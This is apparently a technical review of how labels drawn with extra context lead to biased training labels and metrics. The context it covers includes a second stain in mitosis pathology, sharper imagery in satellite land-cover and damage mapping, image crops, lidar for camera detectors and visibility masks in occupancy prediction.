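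Some teams have taken their labels from PHH3 alone. In *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, Tellez and colleagues (2018) had four observers label candidate cells on PHH3 slides, trained a network on those labels, and transferred its detections to the matching H&E images. In PHH3-assisted labelling, by contrast, an annotator sees both stains and checks the shape of each cell in H&E, which is supposed to exclude cells that an H&E detector couldn't recognise.

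### Thirteen pathologists, with and without PHH3

Ganz and colleagues used 20 tissue regions of 2.37 square millimetres each, half from human tumours and half from dog tumours. Each region had been stained with H&E and scanned, then washed, restained with PHH3 and scanned again, so the two images showed the same cells.

Thirteen pathologists first marked mitotic figures in the H&E images. After a four-week break they repeated the task with the regions renamed and reordered, and this time they could fade the PHH3 image in and out over the H&E image. For each cell they marked, they had to state whether they could identify it as a mitotic figure in both stains, only in H&E, or only in PHH3. Ganz and colleagues discarded the PHH3-only marks, so each remaining mark was a pathologist's claim that the cell had a clear mitotic shape in H&E.

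They measured agreement by comparing each pathologist's marks with the consensus of the other twelve, which contained every cell that at least six of those twelve had marked. With PHH3, precision (the share of a pathologist's marks that were in the consensus) rose from 0.53 to 0.78. Recall (the share of consensus cells that the pathologist had marked) rose from 0.67 to 0.77, but this change was not statistically significant. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The number of cells marked by at least six of all thirteen pathologists rose from 252 to 549, with 308 added and 11 dropped.

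The pathologists may have overlooked the new cells the first time, or they may have attributed to them a shape that H&E doesn't show. Experts do overlook things. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

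Ganz and colleagues separated the explanations by showing three experienced pathologists the 308 cells in H&E only. The pathologists did not have to search for the cells, so they could not overlook any. A third of the images were lookalikes, and the pathologists did not know the proportion, so they could not assume that every cell was a mitotic figure. At least two of the three could not recognise 172 of the 308 cells (56%) as mitotic figures. The other 136 are probably cells that people had overlooked or been unsure about, and finding such cells is a benefit of the second stain. In another check, a single pathologist classified 48% of the 308 cells as being in prophase or prometaphase, the two earliest stages of mitosis.

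The 172 cells are the evidence for hindsight bias. For each one, at least six pathologists who could see PHH3 said the shape was clear in H&E, even though they had a separate label for cells that were clear only in PHH3. Most of the experts who saw the same cell without PHH3 said the shape was not clear.

The figure of 172 is uncertain because the three experts often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert rejected about half of the cells, a kappa of 0.20 means that they were unanimous on about 40% and split two to one on the rest. Another panel could have rejected a rather different set. Ganz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of the cells, which is reasonable because the cells were selected as ones that most pathologists had not marked in H&E.

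The panel also had no baseline, because it judged new cells and lookalikes but none of the cells that the thirteen had already agreed on from H&E alone. If it would have rejected a fifth of those too, some of the 172 rejections reflect ordinary differences in strictness. Practice and training could also explain part of the rise in agreement, since the H&E phase always came first and the pathologists trained in PHH3-assisted labelling before the second phase. They are a less plausible explanation for the cells that the panel rejected, unless the training made people more lenient about shape.

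*Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* reports a similar gap in the labels of the earlier mitosis competition. One expert relabelled 98 test regions using both H&E and PHH3 stains, and had to leave out brown cells without a mitotic shape in H&E. This gave 15.0% more mitotic figures than a majority vote of three experts using H&E, and 28.78% of the PHH3-assisted figures were missing from that vote. A later review found that only 1.08% of the missing cells had a characteristic shape that the H&E experts should have recognised.

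That is far below the 44% of new cells that Ganz and colleagues' panel found recognisable, but the two numbers are compatible. In the competition, a detection model had already searched the H&E images for cells the first expert had overlooked, so fewer remained for PHH3 to reveal. The review also required a characteristic shape, which is a stricter standard. The competition's expert used PHH3 openly to decide borderline cases, so labels can depend on a stain the model will not have, even when the stain does not bias what the annotator believes he sees.

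### Blurred faces and old scans

Psychologists have studied the same kind of judgement with simpler pictures. In *The "Saw-It-All-Along" Effect* (2004), Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that gradually became clear, and recorded when they recognised each face. Afterwards, the participants either recalled how blurred the picture had been at that moment or predicted when someone who didn't know the answer would recognise it. They overestimated how well a naive viewer could recognise blurred faces, and asking them to avoid the bias did not reduce it. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) reproduces an example in which a viewer who knows that a series of pictures shows Harrison Ford can recognise him in one too blurred to identify by itself.

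The effect also occurs with pictures other than celebrity faces and with people other than students. In *We Saw It All Along*, children aged three to five and adults watched pictures of common objects become clear. When they knew the object in advance, they overestimated how early a person of their own age would identify it. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, tested 194 people on visual and verbal tasks and found the bias in every age group, with more of it in preschoolers and older adults. The bias varies with the material. Burgess and Lien (2022), in *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces*, cite an earlier experiment that found it for blurred emotional faces except happy ones. So we cannot infer from the face experiments how large the bias is for cells.

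A pathologist who has seen the brown stain and must decide whether a cell is clear in H&E is making much the same prediction about what a naive viewer would see. Warnings failed in the face experiment, which is a reason to doubt that stricter instructions would solve the problem.

Radiologists face a similar task when they re-examine an old scan after a tumour has turned up. In one study that Schill and colleagues discuss, tumours were "visible in retrospect" in 82% of cases that two or three physicians had originally called normal, some as early as 53 months before diagnosis. The 82% figure doesn't show how many of these tumours the first readers should have caught and how many looked visible only to someone who knew where to look.

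Schill and colleagues tested whether knowing the answer changes only what radiologists say or also what they see. They showed expert readers abnormal mammograms with different amounts of visual noise. Readers who had already seen a clear version were better at identifying the abnormality in the noisiest images, so the bias appears to be partly perceptual. Medical Xpress (2023) suggested in a report on the study that perhaps no radiologist could have identified some of these lesions at first, even though radiologists did so later with more information.

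The noisy mammograms did contain traces of the abnormality, and knowing what to look for helped people use them, which complicates the case against the pathologists' labels. An annotator with context may therefore be reporting something in the image that an annotator without context would miss. The label is then a biased measure of what people can see, but a model might still be able to recover it.

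In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms of women who later developed breast cancer, including some with no visible signs of it. The radiologists' first impressions distinguished even the mammograms without visible signs from normal ones better than chance. If an image can contain usable evidence that nobody can point to, a panel's verdict of "unrecognisable" doesn't prove that the cell's label can't be recovered from the image.

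### Detectors with one stain and with two

Ganz and colleagues therefore also tested how well models could learn from the labels. They used 84 tissue regions from the 2022 mitosis competition that had both H&E-only and PHH3-assisted labels. They split the regions at random into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and repeated this five times. They also tested every detector on the 20 regions that the thirteen pathologists had labelled.

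A small detector with 19.0 million parameters received only the H&E image. A dual-stain version received the H&E and PHH3 images together, but it had 39.9 million parameters and might have done better just because it was larger. A large H&E detector with 51.0 million parameters served as a control for size.

The table gives average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The number after each ± is the standard deviation over the five splits.

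| Test regions | Detector | Trained on H&E labels, tested on H&E labels | Trained on H&E labels, tested on PHH3-assisted labels | Trained on PHH3-assisted labels, tested on H&E labels | Trained on PHH3-assisted labels, tested on PHH3-assisted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | small, H&E | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| Competition | large, H&E | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.06 |
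| Competition | dual-stain | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Thirteen pathologists | small, H&E | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| Thirteen pathologists | large, H&E | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| Thirteen pathologists | dual-stain | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.05 |

The clearest result is the dual-stain detector's advantage on PHH3-assisted labels. When trained and tested on them, it scored 0.79 and 0.81, while the large H&E detector scored 0.69 and 0.60 despite having more parameters. When trained and tested on labels made from H&E alone, the two detectors had identical scores. The second stain helped to predict the labels only when the annotator had used it, which is consistent with I(Y;Z|X) being above zero for the PHH3-assisted labels and close to zero for the H&E-only labels.

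Ganz and colleagues also write that H&E detectors did worse when either their training labels or their test labels were PHH3-assisted. The table supports the claim about test labels, since scores against PHH3-assisted labels were lower in seven of eight comparisons and unchanged in the eighth.

For training, their claim is too strong. Switching an H&E detector from H&E-only to PHH3-assisted training labels raised its score in four of eight comparisons, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The largest gain was from 0.64 to 0.68, for the small detector on the competition regions, and no gain was larger than the spread between splits. Three of the four gains came when the test labels were also PHH3-assisted, and all three losses came when the test labels were H&E-only. Detectors seem to do slightly better when the people who labelled the training and test images had the same information.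 The results support only a milder conclusion, that PHH3-assisted training labels did not reliably improve H&E detectors even though annotators agreed much more when they had PHH3.

Average precision also depends only on how a detector ranks its candidate cells, so it cannot show whether PHH3-assisted labels improved the probabilities the detector assigns. The theoretical argument for context-assisted labels is strongest for improving those probabilities.

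The training comparison has another problem. According to the study's results section, three raters made both sets of labels for the competition regions, but according to its methods section and the competition's own report, one expert made the PHH3-assisted set. The comparison is therefore between a majority vote of three people without PHH3 and one person's judgement with it. Some of the lack of benefit may come from that person's habits.

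### Removing the unrecognisable cells

Finally, Ganz and colleagues took the thirteen pathologists' PHH3-assisted labels, deleted the 172 cells that the panel had rejected, and scored the detectors again. The H&E detectors improved by a large margin and had their best results on any version of these labels.

This improvement means little in isolation, because deleting cells that people find hard would make almost any test easier. The dual-stain detector trained on PHH3-assisted labels, however, got worse after the deletion, presumably because it still found the 172 cells and each one now counted as a false alarm. The cells were therefore hard to detect from H&E but not in general.

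Such cells can also distort a test score. An H&E detector that found all 377 remaining cells and none of the 172 deleted ones would have a recall of 0.69 against the full set of 549.

But the deletion affected only test labels. Ganz and colleagues did not train a detector on cleaned labels, so they showed that cleaning changes the measured performance of an existing detector, but not that it produces a better one. They still recommend that a panel check PHH3-assisted labels using H&E alone before anyone uses them for training or testing.

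Ganz and colleagues have some evidence that PHH3-assisted training changes which cells a detector accepts. They plotted the 308 new cells on a two-dimensional map of image features and coloured each one by whether most of the trained detectors had found it. For cells in prophase and prometaphase, but not in later stages, PHH3-assisted training moved the boundary between found and missed cells towards less distinct ones. They expect this shift to produce many false positives, since the detector would also accept other cells that look similar. That is plausible and fits the averaging described in the previous section, but it rests on visual inspection of a plot, and they did not count the false positives.

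The main uncertainty is whether the missing information is absent from H&E or was too hard to learn. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that a detector measures information only indirectly, because it may fail to use evidence that is present. They regard this limitation as minor because the human results point the same way, but people and small detectors could both miss the same faint cue. Each training set contained only about 59 regions, and with so few examples a detector can learn that brown nuclei are dividing much more easily than it can learn a faint difference in texture. A much larger H&E training set would be a better test. If the gap between the H&E and dual-stain detectors stayed the same as the training set grew, that would be good evidence that the labels cannot be recovered from H&E.

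The organisers of the 2025 mitosis competition changed their labelling before that test had been done. For the new test regions in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, one pathologist still searched with both stains, but a second then judged each candidate from the H&E image alone, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48. The organisers adopted the study's conclusion but did not replicate its experiment by comparing detectors trained on the old and new kinds of label.

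## Labels made with sharper images

Pathologists in the mitosis studies got their extra information from a second stain, while people who label satellite images often get it from a sharper image of the same ground. The model's lack of this information is easier to explain for satellite images, because the main cause is that the model's input has larger pixels.

### Objects smaller than a pixel

The European Sentinel-2 satellites record visible light in pixels that each cover 10 by 10 metres of ground. A pixel's value in each colour band is roughly the average brightness over those 100 square metres. Suppose one pixel covers a shed with a 25-square-metre roof and the grass around it. If the roof reflects 40% of the light in some band and the grass 10%, the pixel's value is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.175. A pixel of drier grass that reflects 17.5% everywhere has the same value. Other bands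 or neighbouring pixels may distinguish the two, but the image doesn't show the shed's outline. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, about 280 pixels would cover the roof.

The same problem occurs with smaller objects in images from sharper satellites. *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes labelling people in images where each person is a blurred speck that looks similar to a street lamp or a patch of asphalt. The annotators opened Google Earth images of the same place from other dates and ruled out the specks that had not moved. A detector that receives only a single image can't make that comparison, although it might learn that lamps tend to stand along roads.

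### Dynamic World

Dynamic World is a global land-cover map that Google developed with the National Geographic Society and the World Resources Institute. Its model assigns each 10-metre pixel of a new Sentinel-2 image to one of nine classes, such as water, trees, crops or built area. *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping* (Brown, Brumby and colleagues, 2022) reports that 25 people experienced in interpreting satellite images labelled about 4,000 tiles, each 5.1 kilometres across, and 45 less experienced people labelled another 20,000.

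The annotators drew outlines directly on the Sentinel-2 tile. They could also open a sharper image of the same place in Google Maps and ground photographs in Google Street View, and they had the tile's date and coordinates. The model receives only the Sentinel-2 image. Brown and colleagues state that they assume one such image contains enough information to recover the class of each pixel.

This is more plausible because the protocol told annotators to ignore anything smaller than 50 by 50 metres, or 25 pixels, so a single shed or a house like those in the mapping agency's bright patches would not get its own label. But the rule only limits how small a labelled area can be. A 50-metre patch of pasture may have the same colour in the tile as one of young wheat, but a photograph from the roadside would show which is which.

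The instructions also told annotators not to assume that an area is flooded because another image shows flooding there, so the label should describe the area on the date of the tile. But the same instructions list seasonally flooded areas as an example of flooded vegetation, and nobody can tell from one image that a flood is seasonal. The rule about other images also requires annotators to disregard something they have just seen, which the blurred-face experiments suggest is difficult.

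Finally, Brown and colleagues softened the labels. They reduced the target probability for the annotator's class, initially 1, by 0.2 for experts and 0.3 for non-experts, then spread the amount removed evenly over all the classes. With nine classes, an expert's label becomes 0.8 + 0.2/9, or about 0.82, for the chosen class and about 0.02 for each of the others.

Softening helps against memorised labels, because an output of 0.99 no longer gives the lowest loss. It does not target hidden context, since it softens the label for a lake as much as the label for a field that only a street photograph could identify. It also distorts the averages that the model would otherwise learn. If experts label 60% of a set of lookalike patches "crops" and 40% "grass", the model's best outputs after softening are 0.50 and 0.34, with the remaining 0.16 spread over seven classes that never occur in those patches.

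The study does not isolate the effect of the extra imagery. On 409 test tiles, the model agreed with the experts' consensus on 73.8% of pixels. Non-experts, who had the extra imagery, agreed with the consensus on 77.8%, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of pixels. The small gap could mean that the sharper images added little, or that the non-experts seldom opened them. To tell which, Brown and colleagues would have needed some annotators to label the same tiles from the Sentinel-2 image alone.

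One reported error looks like the averaging described earlier. In arid Texas shrubland with no cultivated land, the model gives "crops" and "shrub" probabilities near 0.5 each. This would be expected if annotators had used sharper images to separate fields from scrub that look alike at 10 metres, but the model could also have failed to learn a difference that is visible at 10 metres. Users can at least see the uncertainty, because Dynamic World publishes the probabilities of all nine classes along with the most likely one.

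### Five years of sharp images, one year of coarse ones

*A global reference data set for land cover mapping* (Lesiv, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection that relies more heavily on sharp imagery. Over five years, 18 trained interpreters used a platform called Geo-Wiki to label about 165,000 squares of ground, each 100 metres across. They divided each square into 100 cells that line up with Sentinel-2 pixels, which gave more than 16.5 million labels. They worked mainly from very sharp images from Google, Microsoft and Esri, and could also consult street photographs, series of Sentinel-2 images and graphs of vegetation greenness over time.

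Geo-Wiki's *Global land cover data set at 10m for 2015* lists WorldCover, a European Space Agency map with 10-metre pixels, among the projects the labels supported. According to *Accuracy assessment of global land cover datasets*, a study of forest restoration in Malawi, monitoring projects widely use WorldCover and Dynamic World, but the maps' reliability is uncertain in landscapes of small mixed plots. Many of the objects that matter there are close to the size of a pixel.

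Interpreters chose "Not sure" when their own material was insufficient, for example where sharp imagery was missing. Asia has the most "Not sure" labels, and Lesiv and colleagues suggest that sharp imagery may be less available there. A cell that is unclear in Sentinel-2 still gets a definite label if it is clear in a sharper image, so the "Not sure" labels do not show which cells are unclear in Sentinel-2. The option does prevent the error in the mapping agency example, where annotators wrote "no house" whenever they lacked the sharper image.

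The individual 10-metre labels are also less exact than they look. The project aimed to get the right share of each class within the 100-metre square, so if trees covered 65% of it, the interpreter marked 65 of the 100 cells as trees. Where trees crossed the borders between cells, the interpreter had to choose which cells to mark. Lesiv and colleagues did not correct for small offsets between the sharp images and the Sentinel-2 grid. Training a model on the shares instead of on single cells would avoid most of this noise.

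Annotators for *LandCoverNet* (Alemohammad and Booth, 2020) consulted many images instead of sharper ones. The dataset defines its seven classes by what happens at a place over a year. For example, ground counts as bare only if vegetation never covers more than about a tenth of it. Annotators had to view 24 Sentinel-2 images from 2018 before confirming or correcting a label suggested by a simple model.

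The developer determines whether these labels depend on hidden context by choosing how many images to give the model. A model that receives all 24 images has nearly everything the annotators had, but if it receives only one, that image may show bare soil in the dry season and be labeled "cultivated" because crops grew there six months later.

Alemohammad and Booth also considered pixel size when choosing their classes, noting that existing class lists do not account for whether the satellite can resolve each class. Three annotators checked every pixel, and all three agreed on 60% of them. Their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because all three started from the same suggested label and could submit it unchanged.

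### Drone and satellite labels of the same buildings

None of these projects measured how much the labels would change if annotators had only the coarser image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by comparing two sets of labels for the same 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. One set came from drone images with pixels of about 2 to 5 centimetres, and the other from satellite images with pixels of about 30 to 64 centimetres, taken at most five days before or two days after the drone images.

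Both sets used the same scale, which runs from "no damage" through "minor damage" (such as missing roof tiles) and "major damage" (such as a partly collapsed wall) to "destroyed". An "un-classified" label covers outlines that contain no obvious building. The 83 people who labelled the satellite images, and the reviewers who corrected their labels, never saw the drone images or labels. The satellite labels are therefore input-only labels for a satellite model, while the drone labels are those an annotator with sharper images would give.

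The satellite and drone labels disagreed on 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and for this estimate Manzini and colleagues chose the image whose label matched the drone label whenever there was one. The labels disagreed on 32% of buildings with the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image, and on 36% with the images that gave the most disagreement.

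Manzini and colleagues also report that satellite labels under-report damage by at least 20.43%. This figure appears to describe how many more buildings are labeled undamaged from satellite images than from drone images, since it comes with the same p-value as the test on the "no damage" category, for which the detailed results give an excess of 20.8% to 21.9%. It is not the share of damaged buildings missing from the satellite labels. For major damage, the reported shortfall is 119.7% to 132.6%. A shortfall can't exceed 100% of the larger count, so these percentages must be relative to the satellite count. On that reading, major damage appears about 2.2 to 2.3 times as often in the drone labels.

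Pixel size could explain this pattern. The two counts did not differ significantly for destroyed buildings, presumably because a flattened house is obvious at either resolution. They differed in the minor and major categories, where the evidence can be a few missing tiles. Of the buildings that had minor damage according to the drone labels, 1.32 times as many were labeled "no damage" as "minor damage" in the satellite labels.

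Some of the 29% is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators. Manzini and colleagues try to rule this out by showing that two satellite images of the same building got different labels in only 7.4% of cases. But their reviewers had looked at all the satellite labels for each building together and changed 23.9% of them, which could have made those labels more alike. The audit had no second set of drone labels, so it cannot show how often two people would disagree about the same drone image.

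Manzini and colleagues expect a satellite model trained on drone labels to report more damage than the satellite image can support, but they did not train one. As with the mapping agency's bright patches, the result depends on how common the hidden damage is. If drone images show damage on 30 of every 100 roofs that look intact from the satellite, a model with a threshold of 0.5 will report no damage on those roofs. If the share were above half, it would report too much damage. Its probabilities would also be too high after a storm that did less hidden damage than the storms in its training data.

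The audit also does not show that the drone labels are correct. It had no reports from inspectors on the ground, and floodwater can ruin a house without leaving any mark visible from above. Manzini and colleagues describe a case after Hurricane Laura in which people mislabelled damage in drone images and repairable houses were demolished. Using satellite labels instead would not solve the problem, because a model trained and tested on them could get a perfect score while underreporting damage just as they do.

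For building damage, Manzini and colleagues advise against reusing one label across different views unless developers can tolerate disagreement on this scale. Developers still reuse labels this way for other tasks when labels are scarce. *High-Resolution Flood Mapping With Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2* (2026) transferred water outlines from Sentinel-2 images to radar images taken within 24 hours. People drew the labels for 61 of its 7,846 radar tiles, and a model given the Sentinel-2 images produced the rest.

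### Shrunken and cropped photographs

The same mismatch occurs in ordinary photographs, because a classifier often receives a smaller copy than the annotator saw. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and at first asked annotators to mark every object they could find. The annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from the surrounding scene. Shrinking a picture from 500 pixels wide to 224, a common input size for classifiers, reduces a 30-pixel-wide object to about 13 pixels.

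Volkov and colleagues changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight, because the old labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The new rule also limits the mismatch, much as Dynamic World's 50-metre minimum does. Some labels still relied on outside information. The team confirmed one snake's species by using a reverse image search to trace the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An expert might have recognised the snake from the picture alone, so this label may still be recoverable from the image.

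Developers also create a mismatch after annotation. During training, they commonly cut a random rectangle out of each picture, resize it to a fixed size, and keep the label of the whole picture. The model receives only the crop, although the annotator saw the whole picture. *Label Refinery* (Bagherinezhad, Horton and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a picture labelled "persian cat" and a crop that contains a ball but no cat.

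In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) took 100 random crops of each validation picture, with areas between 8% and 100% of the original, and compared them with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. The crop missed the object's box entirely in 8% of cases. Only 23.5% of crops had an overlap score above 50%, where the score is the area shared by crop and box divided by the total area they cover together. The second figure overstates the problem, because a crop showing only a dog's head can have a low score and still be easy to label.

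Both teams responded by giving each crop its own label. Bagherinezhad and colleagues trained a network on the original labels, ran it on every crop, and used its output probabilities as labels for a second network. The first network received only the crop, so these are input-only labels that estimate the average, P(Y|X). When both networks were ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the second reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.7% for the first. The new labels added no information, so the gain probably came from replacing noisy individual labels with their averages.

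Yun and colleagues used a stronger classifier to score each region of a picture once, then labeled each crop with the average scores for the area it covered. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9%. They also tested the two changes separately. Allowing several classes per picture, without regard to location, gave 78.5%, and allowing only one class but choosing it by location gave 78.4%. Matching the label to the crop therefore added 0.9 points on its own and 0.4 points when several classes were already allowed. Some hidden context remained, because the stronger classifier processed the whole picture and its score for one region could depend on pixels outside the crop.

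An approach that takes less work is to make the label less certain when less of the picture remains. *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) does this. It found that more aggressive crops with unchanged labels raised the error rate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, from 20.80% to 22.99%. The method doesn't account for which part of the picture is missing, so in a photograph of a cat, losing a strip of sky weakens the label as much as losing the same area of the cat.

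The effect of cropping also depends on the rest of the training method. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) studied images that contained several objects but in which annotators had labeled only one. Cropping made one training method worse, probably because it sometimes cut out the labeled object, but improved two others.

Chou (*You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, 2026) trained 522 models on ImageNet and found that very small crops can even help. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of training epochs (passes through the training pictures) and minimum crop size.

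| Training length | Crops down to 2.5% of the picture | Down to 10% | Down to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 67.08 | 68.26 | 69.67 |
| 90 epochs | 76.81 | 77.21 | 77.16 |
| 300 epochs | 79.80 | 79.62 | 78.86 |

The smallest crops lowered the score by 2.6 points in short training but raised it by 0.9 in long training. This is probably because a model trained on the same pictures 300 times can memorise them, and small crops make each pass different enough to prevent this. The models also receive much more than a small crop in testing, so the object is usually in view and the wrong labels on empty crops matter less. A satellite model doesn't have this advantage, because its images are as coarse in use as in training.

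## Labels made with other sensors, other views or later moments

Annotators sometimes use a different sensor, another viewpoint or a later moment. A sharper image shows the same scene in more detail, but these sources may lead annotators to label things outside the model's view altogether. This is common in data for self-driving cars and in wildlife photography. It also happens when a model learns to act by copying a demonstrator who sees more than it does.

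### Boxes drawn in lidar

Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, a scanner that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions where pulses hit something. Annotators usually draw boxes around cars and people in this point cloud, because it shows how far away each object is. Developers often use these boxes to train a detector that receives only a camera image.

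Some of the boxes contain objects that the camera can't see. The lidar and the camera sit in different places on the car, and annotators can step through earlier and later frames, so a box may mark a pedestrian behind a parked van. In *Addressing Training Bias via Automated Image Annotation*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) propose a system with a more extreme version of this problem. It labels pedestrians by locating their phones over Wi-Fi, and radio signals pass through or around obstacles. They conclude that developers must find and remove the labels of people the camera can't see, perhaps by looking for sudden drops in signal strength. They did not measure the harm these labels do.

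They did measure the effect of missing labels, because some pedestrians don't carry a suitable phone. When they kept the labels for only 30% of the pedestrians in a standard dataset, a detector's miss rate rose from 17.3% to 22.2%, and training on 10,000 more images brought it down to 18%. Extra images are unlikely to help as much with hidden pedestrians, because those images would also have labels on hidden pedestrians.

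A camera image may not show how far away an object is, even when the object is in plain view. An object of height H at distance z appears fH/z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 700, a car 1.53 metres tall at 60 metres appears about 18 pixels tall, and so does a car 5% taller at 63 metres. Other cues, such as where the wheels touch the road, can narrow down the distance, but matching the label requires great precision. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection*, calculate that a box of average car length can be at most 0.62 metres out of place before the KITTI benchmark counts it as wrong. For a car 60 metres away, that is about 1% of the distance.

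Ma and colleagues then replaced parts of a trained detector's output with the true values. Correct sizes raised its average precision for cars from 11.12% to only 11.96%, while correct distances raised it to 38.01% and fully correct positions to 78.84%. They also found that accuracy fell with distance until no detector they tested got any boxes right, so they tried leaving distant objects out of training. The table gives average precision in percent at KITTI's three difficulty levels.

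| Objects used in training | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 16.12 | 12.97 | 10.99 |
| up to 60 metres | 17.45 | 13.66 | 11.68 |
| all, with weights falling steeply around 60 metres | 17.50 | 13.54 | 11.32 |
| up to 40 metres | 14.25 | 11.25 | 9.63 |

Removing objects beyond 60 metres from training, which were 4.5% of the total, helped slightly. Removing everything beyond 40 metres hurt by more than the first cut had helped, presumably because the detector could still learn from many of those labels. This pattern would be expected if the distance in the label became harder to recover as objects got farther away.

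The experiment is weak evidence about hidden context, though, because distant cars also cover few pixels. Ma and colleagues themselves argue that distant cars look so different from nearby ones that learning them interferes with learning the rest. They report no spread over repeated training runs for the gain of 0.7 points at the moderate level. The benchmark also doesn't measure the harm of ignoring distant cars. A detector that gets no distant boxes right anyway loses no score by ignoring them, but a driver at 30 metres per second reaches a stationary car 60 metres away in two seconds.

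According to *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022), most of the position error of camera-only detectors lies along the line of sight. A clearly visible object often gets a high confidence score even when its estimated distance is badly wrong, and the detection then counts as a false positive. The image shows what the object is but not exactly where it is, and the detector gives a single confidence score for both.

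### Space that the cameras cannot see

Boxes describe shapes only roughly, so some driving datasets divide the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and label each one. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents two such datasets. One, Occ3D-nuScenes, has voxels 40 centimetres wide in a grid that extends 40 metres to each side of the car. Each voxel is labelled as free, occupied by something of a given class, or unobserved. The model has to predict this from current and recent camera images.

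Tian and colleagues consider it impossible to annotate such a grid from images, so they use lidar. One sweep is too sparse, so they merge the points from all the frames of a recording, shifting the points on each moving vehicle so that it doesn't smear. They then fill the remaining holes by reconstructing surfaces. The labels for a given moment therefore draw on sweeps recorded after it. If the car passes a parked van and the lidar then detects a bicycle behind it, the bicycle appears in the labels for the earlier moment, when the van hid it from the cameras.

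Visibility masks record which voxels the sensors could observe. Tian and colleagues compute and use them as follows:

1. For the lidar, they draw a line from the scanner to every point it recorded. The voxel containing the point is occupied, the voxels that the line crosses are free, and voxels that no line touches are unobserved. Without this step, places the laser never reached would count as free.
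2. For the cameras, they draw a line from each camera to the centre of every occupied voxel. The first occupied voxel on the line is observed and everything behind it is unobserved, as are voxels that no camera line reaches.
3. They score a model only on voxels that both the lidar and the cameras observed.

For example, a row of ten voxels might lead away from a camera, with the side of the van in voxel 4 and the bicycle in voxel 8. The model should predict that voxels 1 to 3 are free and voxel 4 is occupied. Voxels 5 to 10, including the one with the bicycle, don't affect its score.

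Developers can also apply the mask during training. If they don't, the model learns averages for the hidden voxels, as it would for any labels it can't predict from its input. Since more than 90% of voxels are empty, it will often predict free space behind the van. If they apply the mask, the hidden voxels have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't determine what the model outputs there.

*Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that masked training makes models fill the space behind a surface with more of the same surface, so that a wall becomes a thick block. Models that do this score higher on the usual metric, mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of voxels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over classes.

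Suppose a wall is one voxel thick and, given the model's input, is equally likely to be in voxel 9, 10 or 11. If the model predicts a thin wall in voxel 10, its score on this row is 1 when it is right and 0 otherwise, or 0.33 on average. If it predicts wall from voxel 9 back, the mask removes everything behind the real wall, and the score is 1, 1/2 or 1/3, depending on where the wall is. The average is 0.61, so predicting a thick wall scores higher on average, even though the shape is always wrong.

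Liu and colleagues propose a different score, RayIoU, which sends simulated laser rays through the predicted grid. A ray counts as correct if the first occupied voxel it meets has the right class and its distance is within a set limit of the true distance. They average the results over limits of 1, 2 and 4 metres. Thickening a surface from behind does not raise the score, because it does not change where the ray first hits the surface.

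Masked training raised mIoU but lowered RayIoU for two models, BEVFormer and FB-Occ. BEVFormer's mIoU rose from 23.7 to 39.2, while its RayIoU fell by about one point. FB-Occ's mIoU rose from 27.9 to 39.1, while its RayIoU fell from 35.6 to 33.5. Masking improved RayIoU for most foreground classes, such as buses and bicycles, but lowered it for background classes such as road and terrain. FB-Occ predicted roads that were too high and too thick, which caused large distance errors far from the car.

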